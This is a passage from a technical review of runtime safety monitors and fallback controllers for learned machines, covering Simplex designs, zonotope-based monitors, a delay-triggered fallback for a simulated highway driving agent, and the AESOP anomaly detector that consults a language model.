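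The safety proof follows the same reasoning. The machine starts with a safe plan, and in each cycle the monitor either keeps that plan or replaces it with another it has found safe. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, even if the learned controller and the fallback both malfunction. Checks that overrun reduce performance but not safety. For example, a car whose checks constantly overran would keep braking unnecessarily.

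Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. As the fallback, they used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, this system without the monitor's checks let two of them come within 175 ft of each other, under the 500 ft that counts as a near collision. With the checks, which required a separation of 1,500 ft, the closest pair stayed 1,602 ft apart. In a test with four aircraft, both versions were safe. The original system kept the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart and the checked version 1,600 ft, so the checks let them stay much closer to their intended routes.

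The computing time depends heavily on the machine. A laptop took about 1.5 ms to compute every position that seven simulated robots could reach given sensor errors, and about 2 ms given outside disturbances to their motion. Both times are under 1% of the robots' 300 ms cycle. The aircraft simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating one minute ahead for 15 aircraft would take about 16 s on one processor, or 1.1 s with a processor for each aircraft. The aircraft choose a new command every 2 s, so only the second arrangement would be fast enough.

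### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stays off after a switch, even one caused by a false alarm, until a person turns it on again. Phan and colleagues return control automatically, under a stricter condition than the one for switching away. In their simulated rover, the learned controller resumes when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover can then drive at full speed for at least 0.4 s before the monitor could need to intervene again.

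For machines without such a simple distance rule, the monitor can simulate the learned controller for several cycles and return control to it if no new switch would occur. An earlier design by other researchers returns control only if the machine would stay safe for the next two cycles under any commands. This is more cautious because it ignores what the learned controller would do. A poor return rule makes the system switch too often, but it doesn't make the machine unsafe as long as the monitor checks every command.

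The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The fallback then stayed in control for about 16 s per run, slightly longer than the learned controller's average run on its own. It had to stop the rover, turn it in a random safe direction and drive until there was enough room to hand back control.

Phan and colleagues use this time to retrain the learned controller. While the fallback drives, the learned controller keeps proposing commands. A simulator runs and scores them, with a large penalty for any that would leave the recoverable set. After about 71,000 updates, they tested the learned controller without a fallback from 1,000 starting points. It reached its target in 970 runs, compared with 865 before retraining, and runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement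 might be smaller if they were moved.

Shielding, a related method, corrects individual unsafe commands and leaves the learned controller in control. Engineers derive the shield from formal safety rules and a model of the machine. The original version requires a finite number of states and commands, so engineers must first build a simplified model of any machine that moves continuously.

A controller that trains behind such a filter may depend on it. In another experiment by Phan and colleagues, a filter replaced each unrecoverable command during training, and the controller learned only from the replacements. When they tested it on a simulated pendulum without the filter, it produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while a controller penalized for such commands during training produced none. The filtered controller had apparently never learned which commands to avoid, so a monitor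 would have to override it often in use.

### Fewer false alarms from better predictions

The monitors described so far mostly treat the machine's state as known exactly. But sensors have errors. A monitor can account for these errors by tracking every state consistent with the sensor readings and raising an alarm if any of them is unsafe. It then misses no danger as long as the errors stay within the assumed limits, but it raises false alarms if it overestimates the set of possible states.

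Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, measured how much this matters for a simulated robot arm with five joints that must stay out of a forbidden region. Their monitor describes the possible states by a zonotope, a set with a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*:

$$Z=\{c+d_1g_1+\dots+d_kg_k \;\mid\; -1\le d_i\le 1\}$$

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Each new reading adds to the list of vectors that defines the zonotope, and the list would grow without limit. In the robot example of Mehmood and colleagues, it reaches 364 vectors after twelve steps. The monitor therefore must regularly replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it. The simpler zonotope includes some states that the machine cannot be in, and if one of those lies in the forbidden region, the monitor raises a false alarm.

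Monitors normally use one simplification method throughout, but Krsmanović and colleagues' monitor selects from four at each step. The table gives the share of safe readings that caused a false alarm, with the zonotope limited to one particular size.

| How the monitor chooses a method | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Always uses the best single method | 29.68% |
| Tries all four and keeps the tightest result | 1.96% |
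| Also predicts the next four readings | 1.78% |
| Lets a small neural network choose | 5.08% |
| Lets three small networks vote | 1.92% |
| Lets them vote, with a short search if they disagree | 1.79% |

Most of the improvement comes from switching between methods, and predicting future readings adds little. The method the monitor chose most often gave 39.7% false alarms when used alone. It works well only after another method has brought the zonotope into a suitable shape.

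The researchers timed the monitor on one core of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The arm sends ten readings a second, so the monitor has 100 ms to process each one. The methods that search for the best choice barely finished in time, while the small networks took little longer than the simplification methods. A vote among three networks therefore gives nearly all the benefit of the search in a small fraction of the computing time. These timings are 99th percentiles, so about one reading every ten seconds may take longer.

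As in Simplex, the learned part can only choose among options that are already safe. All four methods produce a zonotope that encloses the original, so a bad choice by the networks cannot cause a missed detection. The monitor missed no violation in about 700,000 readings.

The false-alarm rates are relative to a monitor that never simplifies its zonotope. They exclude alarms caused by the sensor errors themselves, so the total rate would be higher. Even a rate of 1.8% of readings means a false alarm about every six seconds on average. An arm that stopped at each alarm would do little work, unless the alarms came in clusters.

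### When the guarantee fails

A Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor has a correct model of the machine and a correct estimate of its state, and the fallback works from every state the monitor treats as recoverable.

Even small errors in the model matter. A car that starts braking 25 m from the crate hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) if worn tyres make it brake 10% less hard than the model predicts. The monitor can allow for a range of decelerations, but the guarantee covers only that range. Mehmood and colleagues argue that requiring an accurate model is not too burdensome, since conventional proofs of a controller's safety also require one.

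An error in the state estimate has a similar effect. If the crate is 1 m closer than estimated, the car hits it at 4 m/s even with perfect brakes. The monitor may also miss an obstacle. The corridor rover's monitor discards lidar points above 0.5 m and reduces the rest to three distances, which is enough for a corridor but could hide hazards elsewhere. Heavy rain can cause both braking and sensing errors, since it makes the road slippery and disturbs the lidar.

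Some fallbacks can do very little. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback switches the pump off, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered. The monitor therefore has to predict how far the patient's blood sugar will fall and switch to the fallback while the level is still safe. Its prediction relies on a model of the patient's body, which is harder to get right than a car's braking distance.

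### The price of caution

Designers can protect against such errors with wider margins, but the margins add up. In the example with a 0.2 s check, the monitor has to switch 33.4 m from the crate. Allowing for brakes that are 10% weaker raises this to 36.5 m, and allowing for a 1 m error in the distance raises it to 37.5 m. The car would then brake at 1.5 times its ideal braking distance of 25 m, even when the learned controller was about to brake correctly.

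*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Perception Simplex, the design in which a simple lidar detector runs beside a car's main software. Engineers can calculate the distance within which the detector is certain to find an obstacle of a given height, and from this the highest speed at which the car can still stop. But the detector has no information about where the lanes are, so the car may brake for an obstacle it would have passed safely.

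The new design lets the learned software and the safety layer exchange information. The safety layer uses the learned software's lane detection to choose its response to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it sends information about the obstacle to the learned planner, which can then try again. If the new plan is also unsafe, the safety layer brakes.

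The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. In every run, they made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
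| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision, but the car still took 44% longer than it did with the learned software alone. In a different simulator, the researchers tested the second link with an obstacle in the car's lane. The planner found a safe way past it in 29 of 39 runs, in which Perception Simplex would have had to stop.

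Using a learned output in the safety layer weakens the separation Simplex depends on. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output is independent of the obstacle detection the safety layer checks. They prove that, under that condition, the car remains as safe as before if only obstacle detection fails.

Their formulas also show what happens when lane detection fails at the same time. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane error makes the car drive unsafely by itself, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The car then drives unsafely with probability *f*₁ under Perception Simplex, and with lane information the probability is

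$$f_1+f_2f_3(1-f_1)$$

The size of the increase depends on the values of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, though Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. With *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.8 and *f*₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to 46%, compared with 82% for a car without a safety layer.

Such double failures may not be rare. In the test, a single network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. To keep the detector's errors out of the safety layer, Bansal and colleagues prohibit that layer from using the output of any stage that feeds the detector. But an error in an early stage of the shared network could affect both outputs and still reach the safety layer through the lane estimate.

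The guarantee also applies only when the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe. The lidar in the tests delivered only two readings a second, so a car at 20 m/s would travel 10 m between readings.

Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose the learned software misses obstacles beside the lane 100 times as often as obstacles in it. Based on the test results, Perception Simplex would then stop the car needlessly about 90 times for every collision it prevented, and the version with lane information would do so about 30 times. The simulation ended each run once the car made an emergency stop. A real car that could hand control back to its learned software might lose only a few seconds per stop, if no other vehicle hit it from behind.

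## A driving agent that hands over when its input is late

A Simplex fallback comes with a proof that it can keep the machine safe, but many practical fallbacks don't, and some do part of the job worse than the learned controller. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies a switch to a fallback of this kind. A learned agent drives a simulated car on a highway, and a rule-based controller takes over when the agent's observation of the road arrives too late.

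### An agent trained in a world that waits

The agent learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. During training, the simulator paused while the agent made each decision. Su and colleagues then built a version of the simulator that keeps running during a delay, and tested the agent in it without retraining.

They measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. They reported its tenth percentile, the value that one measurement in ten falls below. They also measured headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead in seconds, and lane-departure probability, the share of decision steps in which the car is outside its lane.

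With a fixed delay of 0.10 s, the agent almost never left its lane (probability 0.0001). The probability rose to 0.0328 at 0.15 s, 0.2316 at 0.20 s, and 0.5416 at 0.30 s. The tenth percentile of time to collision fell from 28.0 s without delay to 11.7 s with a 0.30 s delay.

Other networks, tested in the more detailed CARLA simulator, also do much worse when the delay rises from 100 to 200 ms. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, at most 25% of drives had a collision when the added delay was 100 ms or less, compared with 83 to 100% at 200 ms. *SWIFT* (2026) tested longer delays. Its average driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for infractions, fell from 75.6 out of 100 at 100 ms to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1,000 ms. In both tests, a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second, so the results combine the harm from both.

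Delays that vary can be better or worse than a fixed delay with the same mean. When the delay varied at random with a mean of 0.10 s, the lane-departure probability was 0.0063, compared with 0.0001 for a constant 0.10 s. At a mean of 0.20 s, the probability was 0.1152, half that for a constant 0.20 s. The steep rise in lane-departure probability between delays of 0.10 and 0.20 s can explain both results. If the delays are exponentially distributed, 22% exceed 0.15 s when the mean is 0.10 s, and those long delays cause the lane departures. When the mean is 0.20 s, 39% are shorter than 0.10 s, which the agent handles well.

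### The switch as a timed automaton

Su and colleagues describe the switch as a timed automaton. This is a state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate and can restart from zero. A condition on the clocks, called a guard, determines when the machine may move from one state to another. The switch works as follows:

1. It picks a setting, which consists of a time threshold *t* and one of the fallbacks, and starts a clock.
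2. If the next observation arrives before the clock reaches *t*, the learned agent chooses the car's action, and the cycle starts again.
3. If the clock reaches *t* first, control passes to the fallback, which waits for the observation and then chooses the action.
4. The fallback stays in control for a minimum number of steps, set to four in the published model, and until a condition such as the state of the road allows it to hand back.

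The agent decides about once a second, so a single late observation puts the fallback in charge for at least four seconds.

The fallback needs the same late observation, so handing over can help only if the fallback copes better with the delay or drives cautiously enough to leave more room.

The clock also measures only the wait for the observation. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out that only the total of the observation, computing and execution delays matters for a decision. If the observation arrives on time but the network takes 0.3 s to process it, the basic switch does not react. A second guard on the arrival of the agent's answer would catch this delay.

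### From clocks to probabilities

A timed automaton defines what can happen but not how likely it is, so Su and colleagues convert it into a Markov decision process to compare settings. In this kind of model, a decision-maker chooses an action at certain points, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

The conversion keeps the designer's choices as choices and replaces every guard that depends on the outside world with a probability. For the arrival of the observation, the researchers assumed an approximately exponential delay with a mean of 0.2 s:

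$$P(\text{delay}>t)=e^{-t/0.2}$$

Under this assumption, 61% of observations miss a threshold of 0.1 s and 37% miss one of 0.2 s.

The full model has 20 probabilities, five for each of four settings. They cover the fallback taking over, the fallback handing back, a short time to collision, a short headway and the car staying in its lane. The takeover probabilities come from the formula, and the researchers estimated the others by counting how often each event occurred in simulation.

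Each step then adds to several running totals. In a drive of 40 steps, each step outside the lane adds 1/40 to one total, so the final total is the share of steps outside the lane. Another total is a control penalty, which increases by 1 for each step under the learned agent and by 2 for each step under the fallback. The fallback is less desirable in normal conditions because its behaviour is restricted.

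### The four settings

The two fallbacks are variants of a rule-based controller that uses only headway and time to collision. Either can take over after 0.1 s or 0.2 s, which gives four settings. The table shows their scores at a mean delay of 0.2 s, with the simulated agent alone for comparison. Each step has a cost of 1 under the agent and 2 under the fallback, so an average cost of 1.85 means that the fallback drives in 85% of steps.

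| Setting | Steps under the fallback | Time to collision below 14.5 s | Headway below 4.0 s | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback 1 after 0.1 s | 85% | 0.068 | 0.316 | 0.164 |
| Fallback 2 after 0.1 s | 93% | 0.031 | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| Fallback 1 after 0.2 s | 89% | 0.066 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| Fallback 2 after 0.2 s | 93% | 0.031 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| No switch | 0% | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.115 |

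At this delay, the design mostly replaces the learned agent with the fallback. The choice of fallback matters far more than the threshold. Fallback 2 halves the share of steps with a short time to collision compared with fallback 1, whereas doubling the threshold barely changes that share. With fallback 1, the later threshold increases the fallback's share of the driving although fewer observations miss it, so each takeover must last longer, perhaps because the car is in a worse position by the time the fallback gets control.

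### Searching for the best mix

No setting is best on every measure, so a designer may want to change settings during a drive or choose among them at random. The four scores of each such strategy define a point in four-dimensional space, and together these points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Multi-objective model checking searches this solid without trying every strategy.

The simplest search, an achievability query, determines whether any strategy meets a list of limits. Su and colleagues tried two lists:

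| Measure | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of control | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Time to collision below 14.5 s | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Headway below 4.0 s | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Outside the lane | 0.174 | 0.169 |

Some strategy meets the first list, but none meets the second.

The researchers' own contribution is the convex query, in which the designer sets hard limits that the strategy must meet and a loss function that scores how undesirable each remaining combination is. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped) so that the search cannot get stuck at a point that is best only among nearby points. The documentation for their tool, *MOPMC*, gives a scheduling example that limits time to 14 and energy to 1.25 and minimises the average of their squares.

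The algorithm repeatedly assigns weights to the measures and finds the strategy with the best weighted score. Each answer gives one point on the surface of the solid and a flat boundary with the whole solid on one side. The points found so far span a region inside the solid, and the boundaries enclose a region around it. The search stops when the best permitted point of the outer region also lies in the inner one, within a small tolerance. Otherwise, the gap between the two regions determines the next weights. The result is usually a random mix of several strategies.

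All this computing happens before the car drives. A query took about 2 s on a graphics processor for the 40-step model, which has about 77,000 states, and 92 s for the 200-step model, which has 1.9 million. On the road, the switch only compares a clock with a threshold, so it uses almost none of the time budget.

Su and colleagues then looked for the strategy closest to the unattainable second list by mean squared error. This strategy has an average cost of 1.90 and a lane-departure probability of 0.172. Its scores correspond to a mix of roughly three parts fallback 2 to one part fallback 1.

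### Longer gaps, more lane departures

The researchers ran this strategy in the simulator at five mean delays. The first figure in each cell is for the agent alone and the second is for the agent with the switch.

| Mean delay | Time to collision, tenth percentile | Median headway | Lane-departure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 17.6 s → 17.3 s | 3.8 s → 4.3 s | 0.0063 → 0.0411 |
| 0.15 s | 15.4 s → 19.4 s | 3.7 s → 5.0 s | 0.0354 → 0.0996 |
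| 0.20 s | 14.5 s → 23.7 s | 4.0 s → 5.9 s | 0.1152 → 0.1722 |
| 0.25 s | 13.4 s → 29.4 s | 4.1 s → 6.8 s | 0.1923 → 0.2680 |
| 0.30 s | 12.7 s → 37.7 s | 4.3 s → 7.8 s | 0.2849 → 0.3567 |

At long delays, the switch keeps the car much further from the vehicle ahead. But it increases lane departures at every delay, because the fallbacks' rules don't use the car's position in its lane. At a mean delay of 0.10 s, the car leaves its lane 6.5 times as often with the switch as without it, and its time to collision is also slightly worse.

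Most handovers at that delay are probably false alarms. If the delays are exponentially distributed, 37% of them exceed a threshold of 0.1 s, but the agent driving alone is outside its lane in fewer than 1% of steps. After each false alarm, a controller that is worse at keeping the lane drives the car for several seconds.

A needless handover reduces performance, for example by slowing the journey, and it also reduces safety if the fallback has faults of its own. Engineers often consider only the loss of performance, which is right if the fallback is safe. If the fallback has faults, handing over helps only when the learned controller would do more harm than the fallback in the same situation. A more sensitive trigger causes more handovers in situations that the learned controller would have handled.

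At longer delays, the value of the switch depends on how a designer weighs short times to collision against leaving the lane, as in a performability score. At a mean delay of 0.20 s, the switch lowers the share of steps with a time to collision below 14.5 s by 0.060 and raises the share outside the lane by 0.057. It is therefore worthwhile only if a step below 14.5 s is at least about as harmful as a step outside the lane. Many steps below 14.5 s are harmless, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 2.5 s. The lowest one per cent of times to collision, or a count of collisions, would measure danger better than the tenth percentile does.

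### What the optimum guarantees

Su and colleagues class lane keeping, headway and time to collision as hard requirements. Their method can enforce such requirements, but the strategy they tested comes from a query that treats all four limits as targets to approach. The strategy misses two of them, lane departure and time to collision. If the query had set the same limits as hard constraints, the algorithm would have reported that no solution exists.

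Lane keeping also had almost no influence on the choice of strategy, because the four settings differ by only 0.011 in lane departures but by 0.13 in short headways. The squared distance from the target is at most 0.00004 for lane departures and up to 0.009 for headway. At every delay in the simulations, the optimised strategy left the lane more often than an equal mix of the four settings. The method permits weighting the errors, which would correct this.

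The search also left out never switching. At a mean delay of 0.20 s, the agent alone has a lane-departure probability of 0.1152, while the lowest for any strategy in the search is 0.1639. With a hard limit of 0.12, the search would find no acceptable strategy, even though the agent alone meets the limit. If switching must not make lane keeping worse, none of the four settings is acceptable with these fallbacks.

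Even a hard limit would apply only to the average across drives. If a lottery gives half the drives a lane-departure probability of 0.15 and the other half 0.19, the average is 0.17, which satisfies a limit of 0.174 even though half the drives exceed it.

### Assumed delays and estimated probabilities

The predictions match the simulator closely. For the equal mix of settings at a mean delay of 0.20 s, the Markov decision process gives a lane-departure probability of 0.1698, and the simulation gave 0.1695. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the prediction uses averages from the same simulator. In the published model, the probability of leaving the lane depends on the chosen setting but not on which controller is driving. For a single setting, the analysis therefore returns the average the researchers put in.

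To test robustness, Su and colleagues raised and lowered the 20 probabilities by up to 15% and repeated the query. The results spread out as the changes grew, but their medians stayed close to the original values. The test covers modest errors in the estimates, but a wrong assumption about the mean delay has a much larger effect and shifts all the handover probabilities at once. If the true mean is 0.1 s instead of 0.2 s, the share of observations that miss a 0.2 s threshold drops from 37% to 14%, a fall of 63%. For that threshold, changes of up to 15% cover only mean delays between about 0.17 and 0.23 s.

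The exponential shape is also questionable. With a mean of 0.2 s, it implies that one observation in twenty is more than 0.6 s late. The driving software that Liu and colleagues measured took about 0.2 s at worst, although a slow sensor or network link could add to that.

The model also assumes that a late observation does not change the chance that the next one will be late. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, recorded delays on a WiFi network and found that they depend on time. A late observation is a reason to keep the fallback in charge for several steps only if late observations come in clusters.

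The results also come from one agent in one simulator. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the fallback, and they plan to repeat the work in CARLA.

### Training the agent for delay

The agent in these tests was trained without delays. Su and colleagues note that an agent that adapts to elapsed time could reduce the harm by itself, but they expect that an agent that allows for unpredictable delays would drive slowly and brake early even when its input is on time.

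With a constant delay of τ steps, the agent sees an old state of the world, as *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) sets out:

$$o_t=s_{t-\tau}$$

To act well, the agent has to work out where the car is now. That depends on commands it has already sent, since a car that began braking 0.2 s ago is moving more slowly than in the agent's last observation. A common remedy is to give the agent that observation and a list of the commands whose effects do not yet appear in it.

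This works best when the delay is constant. Designers can make it constant by holding every command until the longest possible delay has passed, but then the machine always reacts as slowly as in the worst case. If the delay is usually 0.1 s and at most 0.5 s, a car at 20 m/s travels an extra 8 m before it responds to most events. Pausing until late data arrive is no better. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that detects a sudden obstacle with its fast sensor but could crash if it waited for its slower ones.

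Wikman and colleagues avoid the worst-case wait by having the agent prepare a separate answer for each possible delay. For an observation made at step *t*, it sends a table of actions to a small buffer on the machine:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a_1^{t+1}&a_2^{t+1}&\cdots\\ a_1^{t+2}&a_2^{t+2}&\cdots\\ \vdots&\vdots&\end{pmatrix}$$

If the table arrives three steps after the observation, the machine uses the third row. It starts with the first action in that row and continues along the row until a newer table arrives. This works even if the delay isn't known in advance, and the machine never runs out of commands. The commands resemble the stored plan of Black-Box Simplex, but no monitor has checked them for safety.

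In tests on simulated walking and running robots, with random delays and with the recorded WiFi delays, the method earned a higher average reward than earlier methods on every task but one, where its result was within the normal variation of the best competitor. That counts against the expectation that training for variable delays must make an agent sluggish. But average reward can hide rare failures, and the machine discards any table that arrives later than its last row allows for.

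Nobody appears to have compared a switch with a delay-trained agent on the same car. Training avoids the fallback's faults because the same controller keeps driving, while a switch needs no retraining and can respond to delays longer than any in training. A design could use both, with an agent trained to handle delays of up to 0.5 s and a switch that hands over only when the delay exceeds that. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 s, raising the threshold from 0.2 s to 0.5 s would reduce the share of observations that trigger a handover from 37% to 8%.

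## A fast alarm and a slow second opinion

The highway agent's switch reacts to a late observation, whether or not the traffic is dangerous. Some dangers can't be judged by a clock or a distance rule. A controller should ignore a stop sign printed on a billboard, while a landing pad covered in burning debris is unsafe even though a drone could physically land on it. Large language models can often tell such cases apart, but they may need seconds to answer, and a drone's control loop runs ten or more times a second.

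*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a design that allows time for such a slow check. A fast detector compares each scene with the robot's past experience and raises an alarm if the scene is unusual. A language model then judges whether the anomaly matters and, if it does, chooses a fallback. Until the answer arrives, the planner keeps the robot where it can still carry out the fallbacks.

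### Planning with a way out

AESOP builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a sequence of moves, carries out the first and then plans again from the new state. An ordinary planner of this kind can take a machine to a place from which no fallback works. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, prevent this by computing two plans at every step, one for the task and one for the fallback. The fallback plan has to end in a recovery region, where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as on the ground in a field. If *X* is the set of permitted states, *X*ᵣ the recovery region and *T* the planning horizon, the states *x*ᶠ and moves *u*ᶠ of the fallback plan must satisfy

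$$x^F_{t+k}\in X\;\;(k=0,\dots,T),\qquad x^F_{t+T+1}\in X_R,\qquad u^F_t=u_t$$

The last condition makes both plans start with the same move. If the alarm sounds after that move, the machine is still on its fallback plan, so it can follow the rest, much as Black-Box Simplex follows its stored commands.

The 2023 method deals with failures of learned perception, so its fallback uses only measurements that remain reliable without the learned model. In one simulation, a drone that navigates by camera has to cross a road. It can land on either side but not on the road. The planner slows the drone in front of the road and lets it cross only after finding a plan that would land it on the far side. A planner that looks for a fallback only after the camera fails brings the drone down on the road.

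### A delay of K steps

In the 2023 design, the alarm starts the fallback immediately. AESOP has several fallbacks and waits for the language model to choose one, so the robot has to keep all the options it offers the model open in the meantime. If the answer takes at most *K* steps, the planner computes a plan to each recovery region and requires any two of these plans, *i* and *j*, to agree for the first *K* steps:

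$$u^i_{t+k}=u^j_{t+k}\qquad (k=0,\dots,K-1)$$

The plans then branch, each towards its own region. Each step the robot takes while it waits shortens the shared part by one step. When the answer arrives, the robot can still take any branch or return to its task. Keeping the branches open usually slows the robot down.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the chosen region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the answer never takes longer than *K* steps, that the model of the robot's motion is exact, and that at least one recovery plan exists at the start.

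The delay costs freedom of movement, because each plan has only *T* − *K* steps left after the branch. Suppose a drone that accelerates and brakes at up to *a* wants to keep two landing sites within reach. The best place to wait is at rest, halfway between them. From rest, it can fly *a*τ²/4 and stop again in time τ. With *T* and *K* in seconds, the sites can therefore be at most

$$L=\tfrac12 a\,(T-K)^2$$

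apart. At 2 m/s² and with a 4 s horizon, that is 16 m without a delay, 6.25 m with a delay of 1.5 s and less than 1 m with a delay of 3.1 s. A longer horizon restores the range, but it takes more computing and relies on predictions further into the future.

*Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) measures a related drawback in simulated driving. Its language model prepares plans covering several seconds, so the car can follow one while the model works on the next. The car's speed fell from 73.4 km/h with the shortest plans to 50.0 km/h with the longest, because older plans led to more cautious driving. The car had no collisions at any of the five settings.

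### Setting the alarm threshold

AESOP's fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding *e* with the stored embeddings *e*ᵢ of normal scenes. The simplest anomaly score is the negative of the highest similarity:

$$s(e)=-\max_i\frac{e_i\cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

To set the threshold, the researchers score each normal scene against all the others and take the 95th percentile of the scores. About 5% of similar normal scenes will then raise a false alarm. The threshold gives no guarantee about missed detections, because the calculation uses no dangerous scenes.

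A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a detector that runs ten times a second. If errors were independent, a false alarm would come after 2 s on average, and with a language model that takes 3.1 s to answer, the drone would spend about 60% of its time waiting. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, so they interrupt the drone less often, but one harmless new object could trigger repeated queries. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues suggest that the detector could learn from the language model's verdicts.

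The 2023 method calibrates its alarm on failures instead, which gives a guarantee about missed detections. The researchers record complete runs in the new conditions, together with the machine's true position. From each run in which perception fails, they take the anomaly score at the first step where the error exceeds the planner's limit. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score at the first failure is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded ones. The monitor therefore sounds the alarm unless the current score lies among the lowest fraction δ of the recorded failure scores. With *n* recorded failures, the probability of a missed detection in a run where perception fails is at most

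$$\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}+d$$

where *d* measures how much the failures in use differ from the recorded ones. Using only the first failure in each run avoids the problem that errors in neighbouring frames are not independent.

The difference *d* is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and calibration uses the same planner, with a perfect monitor that has access to the true errors. If the conditions change, *d* is generally unknown. The guarantee also needs many recorded failures. A 5% limit takes at least 20 and a 1% limit at least 100, because with fewer the monitor can meet the limit only by sounding the alarm all the time. A limit of one in a million would take a million.

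Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that follows a runway by camera. They trained its network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. The fallback was to brake to a halt. After 100 calibration runs, they measured both kinds of error in 900 test runs. The share of missed detections stayed within the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would otherwise have failed.

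### How well the two stages judge

The researchers first tested AESOP's fast detector on written descriptions of scenes. The hardest set contained 18,400 scenes from an air taxi's flights. A detector built on MPNet, a small language model with 110 million parameters, classified 93% of them correctly. GPT-4 classified 86% correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered directly. The comparison favours the detector, because its stored scenes covered nearly every normal object and GPT-4 had no such record. The detector's accuracy depended more on the variety of its stored scenes than on their number.

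They then used images from the CARLA driving simulator, with anomalies such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. They measured the times on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone.

| Detector | Anomalies found | False alarms | Time for the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (110 million parameters) | 69% | 5% | 0.028 s |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s |
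| CLIP, directly from the image | 86% | 5% | – |
| GPT-4 with vision, step by step | 89% | 10% | – |

The anomaly detector fast enough for a ten-hertz control loop missed nearly a third of the anomalies, and the one that found 95% of them takes more than three cycles. These figures assume a perfect list of the objects in each scene. When a real object detector supplied the list, the best accuracy was 70%. On routes missing from the stored experience, CLIP raised false alarms on 57% of normal images because it reacted to any unfamiliar scenery, while Mistral, which works from descriptions, raised them on 19%.

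For the slow stage, several language models decided whether an anomaly during the air taxi's flight called for a fallback. The response times come from the drone experiment.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies it acted on | Harmless ones it acted on | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% | – |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% | – |
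| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

Reasoning step by step made GPT-4 much better at recognising danger, but it is also what makes the answer slow.

### The drone tests

To test the planner, the researchers simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. They assumed that the language model takes at most 1.5 s to answer, and had the planner plan 4 s ahead. In every flight, AESOP reached the landing site that the model chose. A planner that looked for a route only after the model answered succeeded in 15% of flights. One that kept fallbacks open but ignored the delay succeeded in only 23%, because the sites within its reach changed while it waited.

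The 100% figure follows from the proof because the simulated delay never exceeded its limit. It counts arrivals at the chosen site and doesn't measure whether that site was the right choice. The 23% figure understates the performance of the 2023 design, which would have started its fallback at the alarm instead of continuing to fly until the answer arrived.

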